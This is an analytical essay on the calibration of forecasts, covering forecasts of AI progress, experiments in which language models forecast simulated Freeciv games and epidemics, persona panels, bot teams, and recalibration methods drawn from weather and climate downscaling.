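| Correlation between the scores | Chance of all three, superforecasters | Chance of all three, experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 8.8% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 15% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 21% |

Events with a 4% or 7% chance are unusual but not shocking, especially to someone who noticed these questions because the results were surprising. Correlation between the outcomes also affects how strongly the results favour the experts. The experts' probability for the whole set is 17 times the superforecasters' if the outcomes are independent, but only three times if they move together.

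Because the four outcomes are related, missing all four is much weaker evidence of bias than four misses on unrelated subjects would be. But this doesn't make the forecasts good. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and the chance of all four outcomes can't be higher than that, however closely they are related.

### What data would separate the explanations?

All four explanations predict low forecasts when progress speeds up, which is most of what the record contains. They differ in what should happen at other times:

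| Explanation | While the trend is steady | Over many speed-ups and slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated base rate | Forecasts about right | Too low after speed-ups, too high after slowdowns |
| Distributions too narrow | Too many outcomes outside the ranges | Too many outcomes outside the ranges, on both sides |
| One-sided bias | Forecasts too low | Forecasts too low on average |
| One shared surprise | Forecasts about right | Misses come in groups, but no more often than the stated probabilities imply |

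More questions from the same year won't help much in estimating average bias. If the errors on n questions all have correlation ρ with one another, they carry as much information about average bias as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, 50 questions from one year carry as much information as about two independent questions. Ten questions from each of five years carry as much as about nine, if each year's surprises are unrelated to those of other years.

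Forecasters could also state how outcomes depend on one another. Two people might give the same separate probabilities for high scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, but one might put the chance of all three together at 0.2% and the other at 6%. A survey that asks for this joint probability would show that only the first person made a large error about the set. A survey can also test for an outdated base rate by asking people which years of data they used and what growth rate they expect, then checking whether their forecasts lie between the old trend and the new one. If a survey collects percentiles, as LEAP does, researchers can count how often outcomes fall inside people's ranges.

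LEAP's repeated rounds provide a little of this evidence. The panel's forecasts were too low in 2025 and again in 2026, which makes it less likely that a single surprise explains the errors. However, AI progress may have sped up a second time during 2026, in which case the later errors would reflect a second shared surprise. Todd says that he corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

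### Do benchmark trends overstate progress?

The scored records mostly compare forecasts of benchmark results with the actual results. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark results greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, so forecasts based on benchmark trends predict progress that is far too fast.

Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their staff gave to AI. After an adjustment for vague or impossible requests, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark trends were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found that task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June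 and October than benchmark trends would imply.

The growth rate matters more than the gap. If real task length also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. If real task length grows more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer.

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures tasks. It uses the time taken by a generally skilled programmer who is new to the code, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that would reduce the gap to a factor of between three and four. As Naam says, METR and *AI 2027* had both acknowledged such a difference.

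The 80% threshold also hides progress on longer tasks. In its November 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. A model can double its success rate on long tasks while the 80% figure barely changes, because it still fails too often on short ones. Staff may also give models harder work as they improve, which would make progress within the company look slower than it is.

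METR has tried to make its tests more realistic, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where success requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the new AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the benchmark trend, though real, carries over to work whose results are hard to check.

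Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart and prefers market indicators to benchmarks. But forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue as well as benchmark scores. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Both revenue and benchmark scores can rise quickly while AI remains unreliable at much of a researcher's job.

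### When the trend itself changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single test. Five points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's task length, by Naam's rule of thumb. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Under Naam's rule, that rate implies that task length doubles about every four months.

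Suppose the index had risen by only 7 points a year before that. A forecaster predicting two years ahead when the rate changed could extend the old trend, expect the new one to last, or choose the midpoint between the two.

| Assumed growth | Rise over two years | Task length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend, 7 points a year | 14 | 7 |
| Midpoint, 10.5 points a year | 21 | 18 |
| New trend, 14 points a year | 28 | 49 |

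If the new trend lasts, the midpoint is 7 points too low on the index but too low by a factor of 2.6 on task length. When the trend changes, the record contains almost no evidence of whether the change will last.

AI progress may have changed pace again in late 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there had since advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and its own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The change is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic has not released, so outside forecasters had little chance of seeing it early. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth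 in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The cause affects the forecast, because a speed-up due to spending should fade when spending stops accelerating, while one due to AI's own research could strengthen.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows an even sharper break. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. From GPT-5.3 onwards, it fell quickly. METR calculated in November 2026 that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced part of this pattern, and OpenAI acknowledges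 that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026 after three nearly flat years. A forecaster in late 2025 who used those three years as the reference class would have predicted almost no change. It would also have been wrong to conclude from the flat loss that AI had stopped improving, because most of the gains in those years came from post-training. The flat years and 2026 give very different base rates for 2027, and the choice between them depends on why the loss began to fall.

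## Experiments in simulated worlds and with AI forecasters

The year 2026 happens only once, so its outcome can't show whether 20% was the right probability that AI progress would speed up. In a simulated world, researchers can save the state, rerun the simulation from there many times and count how often each outcome occurs. If an event happens in 120 of 400 reruns, its true probability is about 30%, give or take 2 points. Simulating a long history also takes minutes instead of years.

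With such probabilities for many starting points, researchers could calculate how far forecasts should differ between cases at each horizon, then check whether a forecaster's are closer together than that. (A forecaster who sees only a summary of the world should vary somewhat less, because every rerun starts from the full state.)

*ForecastBench-Sim* (FBSim; Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) has so far scored each forecast against a single continuation of the simulation, and it lists repeated reruns as future work. *FutureSim* (2026) replays real news from after the end of a model's training data. Its questions are more realistic than FBSim's, but it can't show what would have happened if something had been different.

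### Forecasting a strategy game

FBSim uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, research technologies and fight wars. Computer players run every civilization. FBSim stops each game at turn 60 and describes the state of the world in a report of about 300 lines, with tables of each civilization's money, land and technology so far. One question is how many cities a civilization called Komi, which has 19, will have at turn 240. Forecasters answer with five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, and the CRPS measures their error. Other questions are yes/no, such as whether Komi will have more than 25 cities. The horizons run from 30 to 210 turns.

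Across nine language models, the average Brier score on the yes/no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.287 at 150 turns, and was 0.264 at 210. Calibrated forecasts should average at most 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, so the models' long-range forecasts were miscalibrated, not just uninformative. The models made almost no errors on questions about turn 60 itself, so misreading the reports can't explain the miscalibration.

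### Stronger models did worse at long range

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) uses the game to compare 28 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. It ranks the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculates the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality, measured by the CRPS. This correlation is 1 if stronger models always forecast better, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if stronger models always forecast worse.

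At 30 turns the correlation was +0.67, and at 210 turns it was −0.42. The reversal came from quantities that can fall:

| Quantity | Declines in the simulated games | Correlation at 210 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases | −0.46 |
| Territory | Fell in 35–48% of cases | −0.36 |
| Population | Fell in 35–48% of cases | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | Fell in 35–48% of cases | −0.10 |
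| Overall score | Protected from sustained decline | +0.12 |
| Number of technologies | Cannot fall | +0.22 |

Only the treasury result is statistically clear by itself. The overall correlation of −0.42 has a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. This accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of games, and Lee and colleagues built the numerical questions from only 11 games. Near-duplicate models don't explain the reversal, however. When Merrill and colleagues drew one model at random from each of 16 release families, the correlation was negative in all 10,000 draws, with a median of −0.61.

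### The error is in the upper percentiles

Merrill and colleagues also scored each percentile separately, using the four quantities that can fall. The correlation between score and capability went from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 for the 90th percentile, but hardly changed for the 10th. Stronger models detected growth and raised their upper percentiles to follow it, but left the lower ones where they were. When the growth stopped, the upper percentiles were far above the outcome.

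The stronger models put too much probability on a fast-growing civilization continuing to extend its lead over the others. This is the opposite of reverting too far to a base rate, which would mean expecting that civilization to end up much like the others.

Stronger models gave wider ranges than weaker models, so they were not overconfident in the usual sense. At 210 turns, the average model's 90th percentile was above only 61% of outcomes, and stronger models came closer to the correct 90%. They could still get worse scores because the penalty depends on the size of the miss. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 times its distance from the outcome if the outcome is above it, and 0.1 times that distance if the outcome is below it.

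Suppose a treasury ends at 100 gold in seven games and 300 in three. A forecast 90th percentile of 200 covers 70% of the outcomes and has an average penalty of 34. A forecast of 1,000 covers all of them, which is closer to the intended 90%, but its average penalty is 84.

Yes/no questions hide such errors, because the squared error of a probability can't exceed 1 however far the forecaster overshoots. On FBSim's yes/no questions, stronger models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. Merrill and colleagues then derived yes/no forecasts from the models' percentiles for the four quantities that can fall. Across all horizons, stronger models did better when these yes/no forecasts were scored by the Brier score (a correlation of +0.50), but worse when the percentiles themselves were scored by the CRPS (−0.51).

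### An epidemic and a straight line

Merrill and colleagues also tried to reproduce the reversal in a setting simpler than a strategy game. They simulated 50 epidemics in which infected people pass on a disease until they recover and become immune. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cut transmission by 30–70%. The language models received the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

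Stronger models did worse at every horizon, with a correlation of −0.62. If daily cases grow by 20% a day, another 210 days at that rate would multiply them by about 40 quadrillion, but the population is at most one million. A weaker model that misses the exponential pattern can't make an error that large.

As a control, Merrill and colleagues used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly. Stronger models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.61. An appendix says the control showed no correlation, but by either account stronger models did not do worse. When the drop was permanent, the correlation was +0.70. The problem therefore arose only when the growth before a sudden drop was faster than linear.

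The capability index reflects many differences between models, so Merrill and colleagues also tested one family, Llama 3.1. They compared a smaller and a larger version, each before and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. On 100 new epidemics, post-training increased the 210-day error at least tenfold in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The larger size also made the errors worse. On straight-line series without a crash, post-training never had such an effect.

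Neither experiment included exponential growth that continued. In that case, a high 90th percentile might have been an advantage.

### Real epidemics, house prices and inflation

The reversal also appeared in several sets of real data, which the models again saw without labels:

| Data | Number of series | Horizon | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases by country | 60 | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
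| House prices in US cities from the end of 2005 | 19 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices during hyperinflation | 12 | 12–48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles cases by US state, 1928–1962 | 1,339 | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| Recent influenza seasons by US region | 50 | All horizons together | +0.14 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the first three sets knowing that the trend had broken, so those results don't show how often a forecaster would meet the problem. The measles data are better evidence, because they include every season with enough records. For measles, the correlation between model strength and forecast accuracy was +0.64 two weeks ahead but had turned negative by eight weeks. Influenza grew less explosively, and the correlation did not reverse.

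In the measles data, most forecasts at 16 weeks were far too low, with only 21% of outcomes below the average model's 90th percentile. Stronger models were closer to 90% here too. But at 20 weeks, five models had average errors of more than 100,000 cases, which suggests that some enormous overshoots outweighed many modest improvements. A score based on the typical error, or on the logarithm of the number of cases, might therefore rank the models differently.

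Context helped in some subjects. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of the COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, one sentence identifying the numbers as data on a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. For hyperinflation, naming the series made no difference, although models asked directly about the episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize Brazilian prices in the late 1980s but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

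### Panels that barely disagree

Researchers can also imitate a panel of experts by asking a language model the same question many times, with a different role each time. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) did this with GPT-4o and 2,368 descriptions of people who knew about European monetary policy. In each role, the model answered 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, using the bank's latest press release and current economic figures. The median AI forecast was about as accurate as the median of the real panel, which had fewer than 60 members in an average round.

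The personas agreed with one another far more than the humans did. The table gives the standard deviation between forecasters, in percentage points of inflation, for a typical round:

| Year being forecast | AI personas | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Next year | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| Two years ahead | 0.039 | 0.255 |
| Long term | 0.009 | 0.210 |

In a typical round, at least half of the personas gave exactly the same number. They agreed most at the longest horizon, where a forecaster knows least about the outcome. Perhaps nearly all of them gave the bank's inflation target. The 2,368 expert personas were in practice one forecaster with one set of documents, since removing their descriptions had no measurable effect on accuracy.

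The personas' disagreement is therefore a very poor measure of uncertainty. Suppose errors in next year's inflation forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A range meant to contain 90% of outcomes would contain about 11% if it were based on the personas' disagreement, and about 58% if it were based on the humans' disagreement. The human range is also too narrow because people share information and miss the same shocks.

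Adding personas barely helps. If the errors of every two personas have a correlation of 0.98, 2,368 personas carry as much information as 1.02 independent forecasters. Their agreement is also no reason to extremize the average, since they haven't seen separate evidence. In the LEAP survey of AI progress, about half of the experts' total variance came from disagreement. Replacing those experts with personas of one model could remove most of that disagreement, even if each persona gave a sensible range.

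A better approach is to ask for a full distribution and check its width against past errors, as weather centres do with the spread–skill ratio. Forecasters can also use different models with different sources, though models trained on similar text may still share many errors.

### Teams of bots

AI systems have become good forecasters on ordinary questions, which usually resolve within months. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but by August 2026 considered the two close in skill (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

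FutureEval, a tournament series run by Metaculus, compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts for yes/no questions and an average of their distributions for numerical ones. A score of 0 means the bots and professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 that summer, a difference that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

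The spring tournament had a similar result. According to Metaculus, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Scores declined as teams grew larger, then levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the bots added to the larger teams.

Shared errors may be part of the explanation, along with low skill. If the weaker bots had made independent errors around the right answer, most of those errors would have cancelled out in a large team. But Metaculus ran about a third of the spring bots itself, mostly with the same prompt, and many bots used the same news service. Bots that miss the same article will err in the same direction, and taking the median of 274 bots doesn't remove that error. Weaker bots may also have pulled the team's forecasts too close to 50%, which recalibration could partly correct. The team scores alone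 can't separate these effects.

The best bots seem to have had some information that differed from one another's. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, but the two groups performed almost equally well as teams. The bots therefore appear to have gained more from combining their forecasts than the professionals did. Different companies had built those bots with their own research methods, whereas the personas all used GPT-4o and the same documents.

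### Conditional questions

A conditional question is about the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if a central bank raises interest rates. It can mean either how likely a recession is after a rate rise or how much the rise changes that likelihood. Central banks often raise rates when inflation is already high, so recessions may be common after rate rises even if the rises don't cause them. Someone deciding whether to raise rates needs to know the effect of the rise itself.

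Researchers can't settle this directly with real history, but they can with the game Freeciv. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing and let both versions continue. In one pilot they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they gave a civilization 500 gold. All nine models in the comparison forecast the altered games better when told about the change, with average gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

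In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 on questions that included a meaningless condition, so the conditional wording alone did not hurt its forecasts. When the condition was a switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than always saying 50%. The model may have misjudged the effect of the new government, or the altered games may have been harder to predict. Rerunning both versions repeatedly would help to tell these explanations apart, because with one run of each, luck can look like an effect of the change.

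In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested earlier AI forecasters on conditional questions. The forecasters did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the task. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump, and in 2026 they still thought AI was worse at these questions than top superforecasters. Cassi, a British company whose bot ranks among the best on Metaculus, is more confident. According to *Open Thread 461*, the company says it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions, so its confidence is weak evidence of their accuracy.

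Forecasts for a scenario such as "if AI progress is rapid" require the same skill. Experts at the institute say that an AI forecaster can't produce them just by being told to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress, because it then gives higher estimates on every AI-related question without working out the implications. Suppose the questions are whether AI will write most new software by 2029, whether programmers will still use today's leading coding benchmark then, and whether power shortages will delay new data centres. Rapid progress should raise the first probability and lower the second, and it could move the third either way, but the AI they describe would raise all three.

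### Do the results carry over to AI progress?

Models that forecast the game better also tend to forecast real events better. Across 30 models, rankings on FBSim's yes/no questions had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark of real-world questions. The correlation was 0.63 for the shortest game horizon but only 0.17 at 150 turns, so the evidence is weakest for the long-range forecasts that matter most here. Freeciv also has fixed rules, and its computer players don't adapt as companies and governments do.

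The reversal depends on growth breaking, as it did in all of the simulated epidemics. In recent years AI progress has mostly continued or sped up, and forecasters have underestimated it more often than overestimated it. High upper percentiles would have helped them, so the experiments don't justify lowering every forecast of rapid AI progress. They do show that a model can identify a growth trend and still account poorly for the chance that it will break.

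Whether the measure can fall also matters. The reversal did not appear for a civilization's number of technologies, which can only stay the same or rise. The same is true of the best score so far on an AI benchmark, but investment and revenue can collapse, as a treasury can.

Even if progress only slows and doesn't reverse, forecast errors can be very large on some scales. If a forecaster expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by 28 points in two years and it rises by 14, she has overestimated the rise by a factor of two. By Naam's rule of thumb, she has also predicted a 49-fold increase in task length instead of a sevenfold one. Her CRPS would be moderate on the index and huge on task length, although both errors come from the same belief about progress.

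The strongest model in the FBSim comparison scored 155 on that index, and Epoch AI gave the best public model 174 in November 2026. Newer models may be better at judging when growth will stop, but greater capability didn't fix the problem within the range that Merrill and colleagues tested.

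## Correcting forecasts one case or scenario at a time

People often need a forecast for a single case, such as the temperature in Prague next Friday or US economic growth if AI progress is rapid. If similar past forecasts were too close together or too narrow, a correction may help. The right correction depends on whether people want the best single guess or a realistic example of what could happen, because one number usually can't be both.

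### The best guess or a realistic outcome

Suppose an outcome and a predictor each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Today the predictor is 2.

| Method | Today's forecast | Variance across forecasts | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink towards the mean | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Inflate to full variance | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Shrink, then add random noise | 1, plus noise with variance 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
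| Climatology | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The shrunken forecast is the best guess. Inflating it restores the missing variance but makes it no better than climatology, and adding noise instead makes it worse than climatology. But the noisy forecast behaves like one run of a reliable ensemble. Many such forecasts together give the right distribution for today, and their average is the shrunken forecast.

The choice also matters for forecasts of AI progress. Suppose an index of AI capability will jump by 30 points in one of the next three years and stay flat in the other two, with each year equally likely to have the jump. The average path rises by 10 points a year and has the lowest expected squared error, but it matches none of the three possible futures. A company checking whether its security plans would work in a sudden jump should test them on a path that contains one.

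### Inflation against randomization

Climate scientists have argued about this choice for decades. A global climate model simulates large weather patterns fairly well but not the temperature at a particular weather station. In a method called statistical downscaling, researchers therefore use past data to estimate local weather from the large-scale pattern. The estimates vary less than real temperatures because the same pattern can bring different local weather. A report by Working Group I of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, describes two ways to restore the variability: inflation, which multiplies every departure from the mean by the same factor, and randomization, which adds noise.

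In *On the Use of “Inflation” in Statistical Downscaling* (1999), the climate scientist Hans von Storch objected that inflation treats all local variability as if the large-scale weather caused it. Inflation also raises the squared error, as in the table, and exaggerates outside influences such as climate change. He recommended adding noise, which he noted might need to persist from day to day or vary with the weather.

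Huth, Kyselý and Dubrovský (2001), in *Time Structure of Observed, GCM-Simulated, Downscaled, and Stochastically Generated Daily Temperature Series*, compared inflation and added noise, using 30 years of data from six stations in central Europe. Inflation did better in most respects. The noise they added was independent from one day to the next, so temperatures changed far too much between days.

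For example, suppose real temperatures on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.8, and the large-scale weather explains half of their variance and has the same day-to-day correlation. Filling in the other half with noise that is independent from day to day lowers the correlation to 0.4 and makes day-to-day changes about 1.7 times too large. Noise with a day-to-day correlation of 0.8 would avoid the problem. The result is therefore evidence against using independent noise, not against randomization in general.

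*Comparison of extremes in GCM-simulated, downscaled and observed central-European temperature series* (Kyselý, 2002) estimated the extreme temperatures that four of these stations should reach about once in 20 or 50 years. Inflation made the hottest days too mild, and even the crude noise gave more realistic values. *Regression-based downscaling of spatial variability for hydrologic applications* (Burger and Chen, 2005) used several methods to simulate two German rivers, with mixed results. The timing of the weather mattered at least as much as its pattern across the region.

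The dispute continued in the 2010s, when Maraun argued in *Reply to “Comment on ‘Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling’”* that inflation is wrong for both prediction and simulation. A prediction should be a mean with a distribution around it, and a simulation should include random variation. If two stations share a predictor, inflation makes their simulated weather perfectly correlated. Inflation also multiplies trends. With a correlation of 0.5, the inflation factor is 2, so a correctly predicted warming of 1°C becomes 2°C.

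Maraun simulated 100,000 cases to test how well each method forecasts whether an outcome will exceed a threshold. The scores below compare each method's Brier score with climatology's. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to climatology, and a negative score is worse than climatology. The "best guess" and "inflated" forecasts are only yes or no, while the probability forecast uses the whole distribution.

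| Threshold and correlation | Best guess | Inflated | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Median, 0.5 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| Top 5% of outcomes, 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Top 5% of outcomes, 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

The probability forecast always did best. At a correlation of 0.5, the best guess almost never predicts an extreme. The inflated forecast predicts extremes as often as they occur, but only about a quarter of those predictions are right.

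Glahn (2016), in *Comment on “Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling”*, agreed that probabilities would be an excellent solution if users accepted them. Many users insist on a single value, however, and Glahn argued that inflation can then be a successful way to forecast rare events. This has some merit, since a forecast that never warns of an extreme is useless to somebody who has to prepare for one. With a correlation of 0.5, the inflated forecast warns of a top-5% outcome whenever its true probability is above about 17%. That is a sensible rule if being unprepared for an extreme costs about six times as much as preparing. If it costs 20 times as much, users should prepare once the probability reaches 5%. Users who have the probability can set the threshold to match their own costs, but they can't do this with only an inflated forecast.

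### Correcting a weather ensemble

Weather centres can correct the whole distribution because they have so many past forecasts. A standard method is nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, in which "nonhomogeneous" means that the width of the corrected forecast can change from day to day. Jewson and two colleagues published it in 2004, after developing it to help value weather derivatives, which are contracts whose payouts depend on the weather. For temperature, it works as follows:

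1. Collect past ensembles for one place and lead time, with the temperatures that followed. Record the mean m and the spread s of each ensemble.
2. Assume that each outcome came from a bell curve with mean a + bm and variance c + ds².
3. Choose the a, b, c and d that give the lowest average CRPS, or that make the past outcomes most likely.
4. Put the new ensemble's mean and spread into the formula.

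Here a and b correct the centre of the forecast, and c and d correct its width. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5, b = 0.9, c = 1 and d = 1.5. An ensemble with a mean of 10°C and a spread of 1°C becomes a forecast of 9.5°C, give or take 1.6°C. If the spread is 3°C instead, the centre stays at 9.5°C and the width grows to 3.8°C either way. A fit with d = 0 would mean that the raw spread carried no useful information, and the corrected forecast would be equally wide every day.

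Forecasters can fit the formula to departures from climatology, separately at each lead time, so that it doesn't undo the justified loss of spread. The mean of a large, reliable ensemble has already moved towards climatology, so b stays near 1 at every lead time. For a single run with realistic variability, b should fall towards zero as the run's correlation with the weather declines.

In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and two colleagues tested a version of this method on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest of North America. They compared it with an ensemble corrected only for average bias. For air pressure at sea level, the typical error of the method's mean forecast was 9% lower, and its distributions were much better calibrated.

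This method produces a bell curve, but users such as river forecasters may need individual runs. Member-by-member adjustment corrects each run xᵢ directly:

xᵢ′ = a + bm + τ(xᵢ − m)

The number τ multiplies each run's distance from the mean of the runs. If an ensemble's spread is typically 1.5°C and its errors are 2°C, τ should be 4/3, so runs of 8, 10 and 12°C become 7.3, 10 and 12.7°C. This widens the distribution for one day without moving its centre, whereas inflation moves the forecasts for different days away from climatology.

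### Keeping places and times linked

If a forecaster corrects each town's forecast separately, she gets a good distribution for every town but loses information about how their weather varies together. An electricity company estimating total demand needs to know whether the towns are likely to be cold at the same time.

Ensemble copula coupling takes those connections from the original ensemble. For each town, the forecaster picks as many evenly spaced values from the corrected distribution as there are runs. She then hands them out in the original order, so the run that was warmest in a town stays warmest there. In this example, the corrected values are 7, 10 and 13°C for Town A and 4, 7 and 10°C for Town B:

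| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, original | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Town B, original | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Town A, corrected | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Town B, corrected | 4 | 10 | 7 |

The sum of the two corrected temperatures has a standard deviation of 4.9°C. If she had paired the same values at random, the standard deviation would have been about 3.5°C, although each town's own forecast would be the same.

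The Schaake shuffle takes the order from past weather instead. The forecaster picks as many past dates as there are runs, ranks the observed temperatures in each town, and arranges the corrected values in the same order. This helps when the model links the towns unrealistically. But unless she picks dates that resemble today, the corrected runs will link the towns the way they are usually linked. Both methods also work across times, so they can keep a cold Monday connected to a cold Tuesday.

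### A calibration slope for each horizon

For yes/no events, the equivalent correction is logistic recalibration, with a separate intercept and slope for each horizon. Developers of AI forecasters call logistic recalibration Platt scaling. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, treats it as a general form of extremizing and discusses how language models tend to hedge, which makes their forecasts too moderate.

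Metaculus tested the correction on bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments. It improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. This is a useful gain for so little work. For comparison, the gap between superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025 was 0.020, though on different questions. The test supports recalibrating fairly short-range forecasts in general, but not using a separate slope for each horizon.

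Comparisons should also give every forecaster the same correction. Phan and colleagues' AI forecaster had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 past Metaculus questions, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. After Platt scaling it scored 0.0934 and appeared to beat the crowd, but nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts.

Estimating a slope takes many outcomes, especially at long horizons. Even when forecasts are calibrated, chance will move the estimate away from 1. The table shows the standard error when half of the forecasts are on each side of 50%:

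| Independent outcomes | Forecasts of 70% and 30% | Forecasts of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.52 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Good long-range forecasts tend to be closer together than short-range ones, which makes their calibration slope harder to measure. With 100 outcomes, each forecast at 60% or 40%, an estimated slope of 1.5 is only one standard error from the perfect value of 1. If a few shared causes drive the outcomes, as in AI, the 100 outcomes may carry no more information than 25 independent ones.

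A wrong slope can worsen the Brier score by more than the bots gained. Doubling the log-odds of calibrated 30% forecasts, as in the first section, worsens it by 0.021.

A change in the mix of questions can also look like an effect of the horizon. In Le's data from Kalshi, the slope for political contracts falls from 1.32 at three to six hours before the outcome to 0.93 at one to three hours, then rises to 1.34 in the last hour. The dip comes from the mix of contracts traded at one to three hours, not from traders briefly becoming overconfident. Contracts about the Trump administration, which had a slope of 1.08, made up 63% of the trades in that period, and a few thinly traded contracts about the Biden administration had a negative slope.

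More flexible formulas make such mistakes easier. Le's model of how slopes depend on subject, horizon and trade size has 72 parameters and explains 87% of the variation in slopes. When Le shuffled the slopes at random, the same model still explained 33% on average. It explained 72% of the variation in groups it wasn't fitted to, but did poorly when those groups covered a whole new subject. A slope fitted to elections is therefore a weak guide to questions about AI.

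It is safer to move each estimated slope towards 1, or towards the average slope at other horizons, and to move it further when the data are noisier. Suppose true slopes usually differ from 1 by about 0.3, and a small set of long-range forecasts gives an estimate of 1.8 with a standard error of 0.5. The estimate should then get a weight of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25), or about a quarter, which gives a corrected slope of about 1.2.

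### Three scenarios for AI progress

A named scenario creates a different problem. Suppose a forecaster describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and predicts how many points an index will rise in each. The variance of her overall forecast follows from the law of total variance:

total variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

Here wₖ, μₖ and σₖ are the probability, mean and standard deviation of scenario k, and μ is the overall mean. The first sum is the average variance within scenarios, and the second is the variance between their means.

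Because the horizon is long, she then decides to be cautious and moves each scenario's mean halfway to the overall mean.

| | Original | Means moved halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (30% chance) | 10 ± 4 | 17.5 ± 4 |
| Moderate (50% chance) | 20 ± 6 | 22.5 ± 6 |
| Rapid (20% chance) | 60 ± 15 | 42.5 ± 15 |
| Overall mean | 25 | 25 |
| Variance within scenarios | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Variance between scenarios | 325 | 81.3 |
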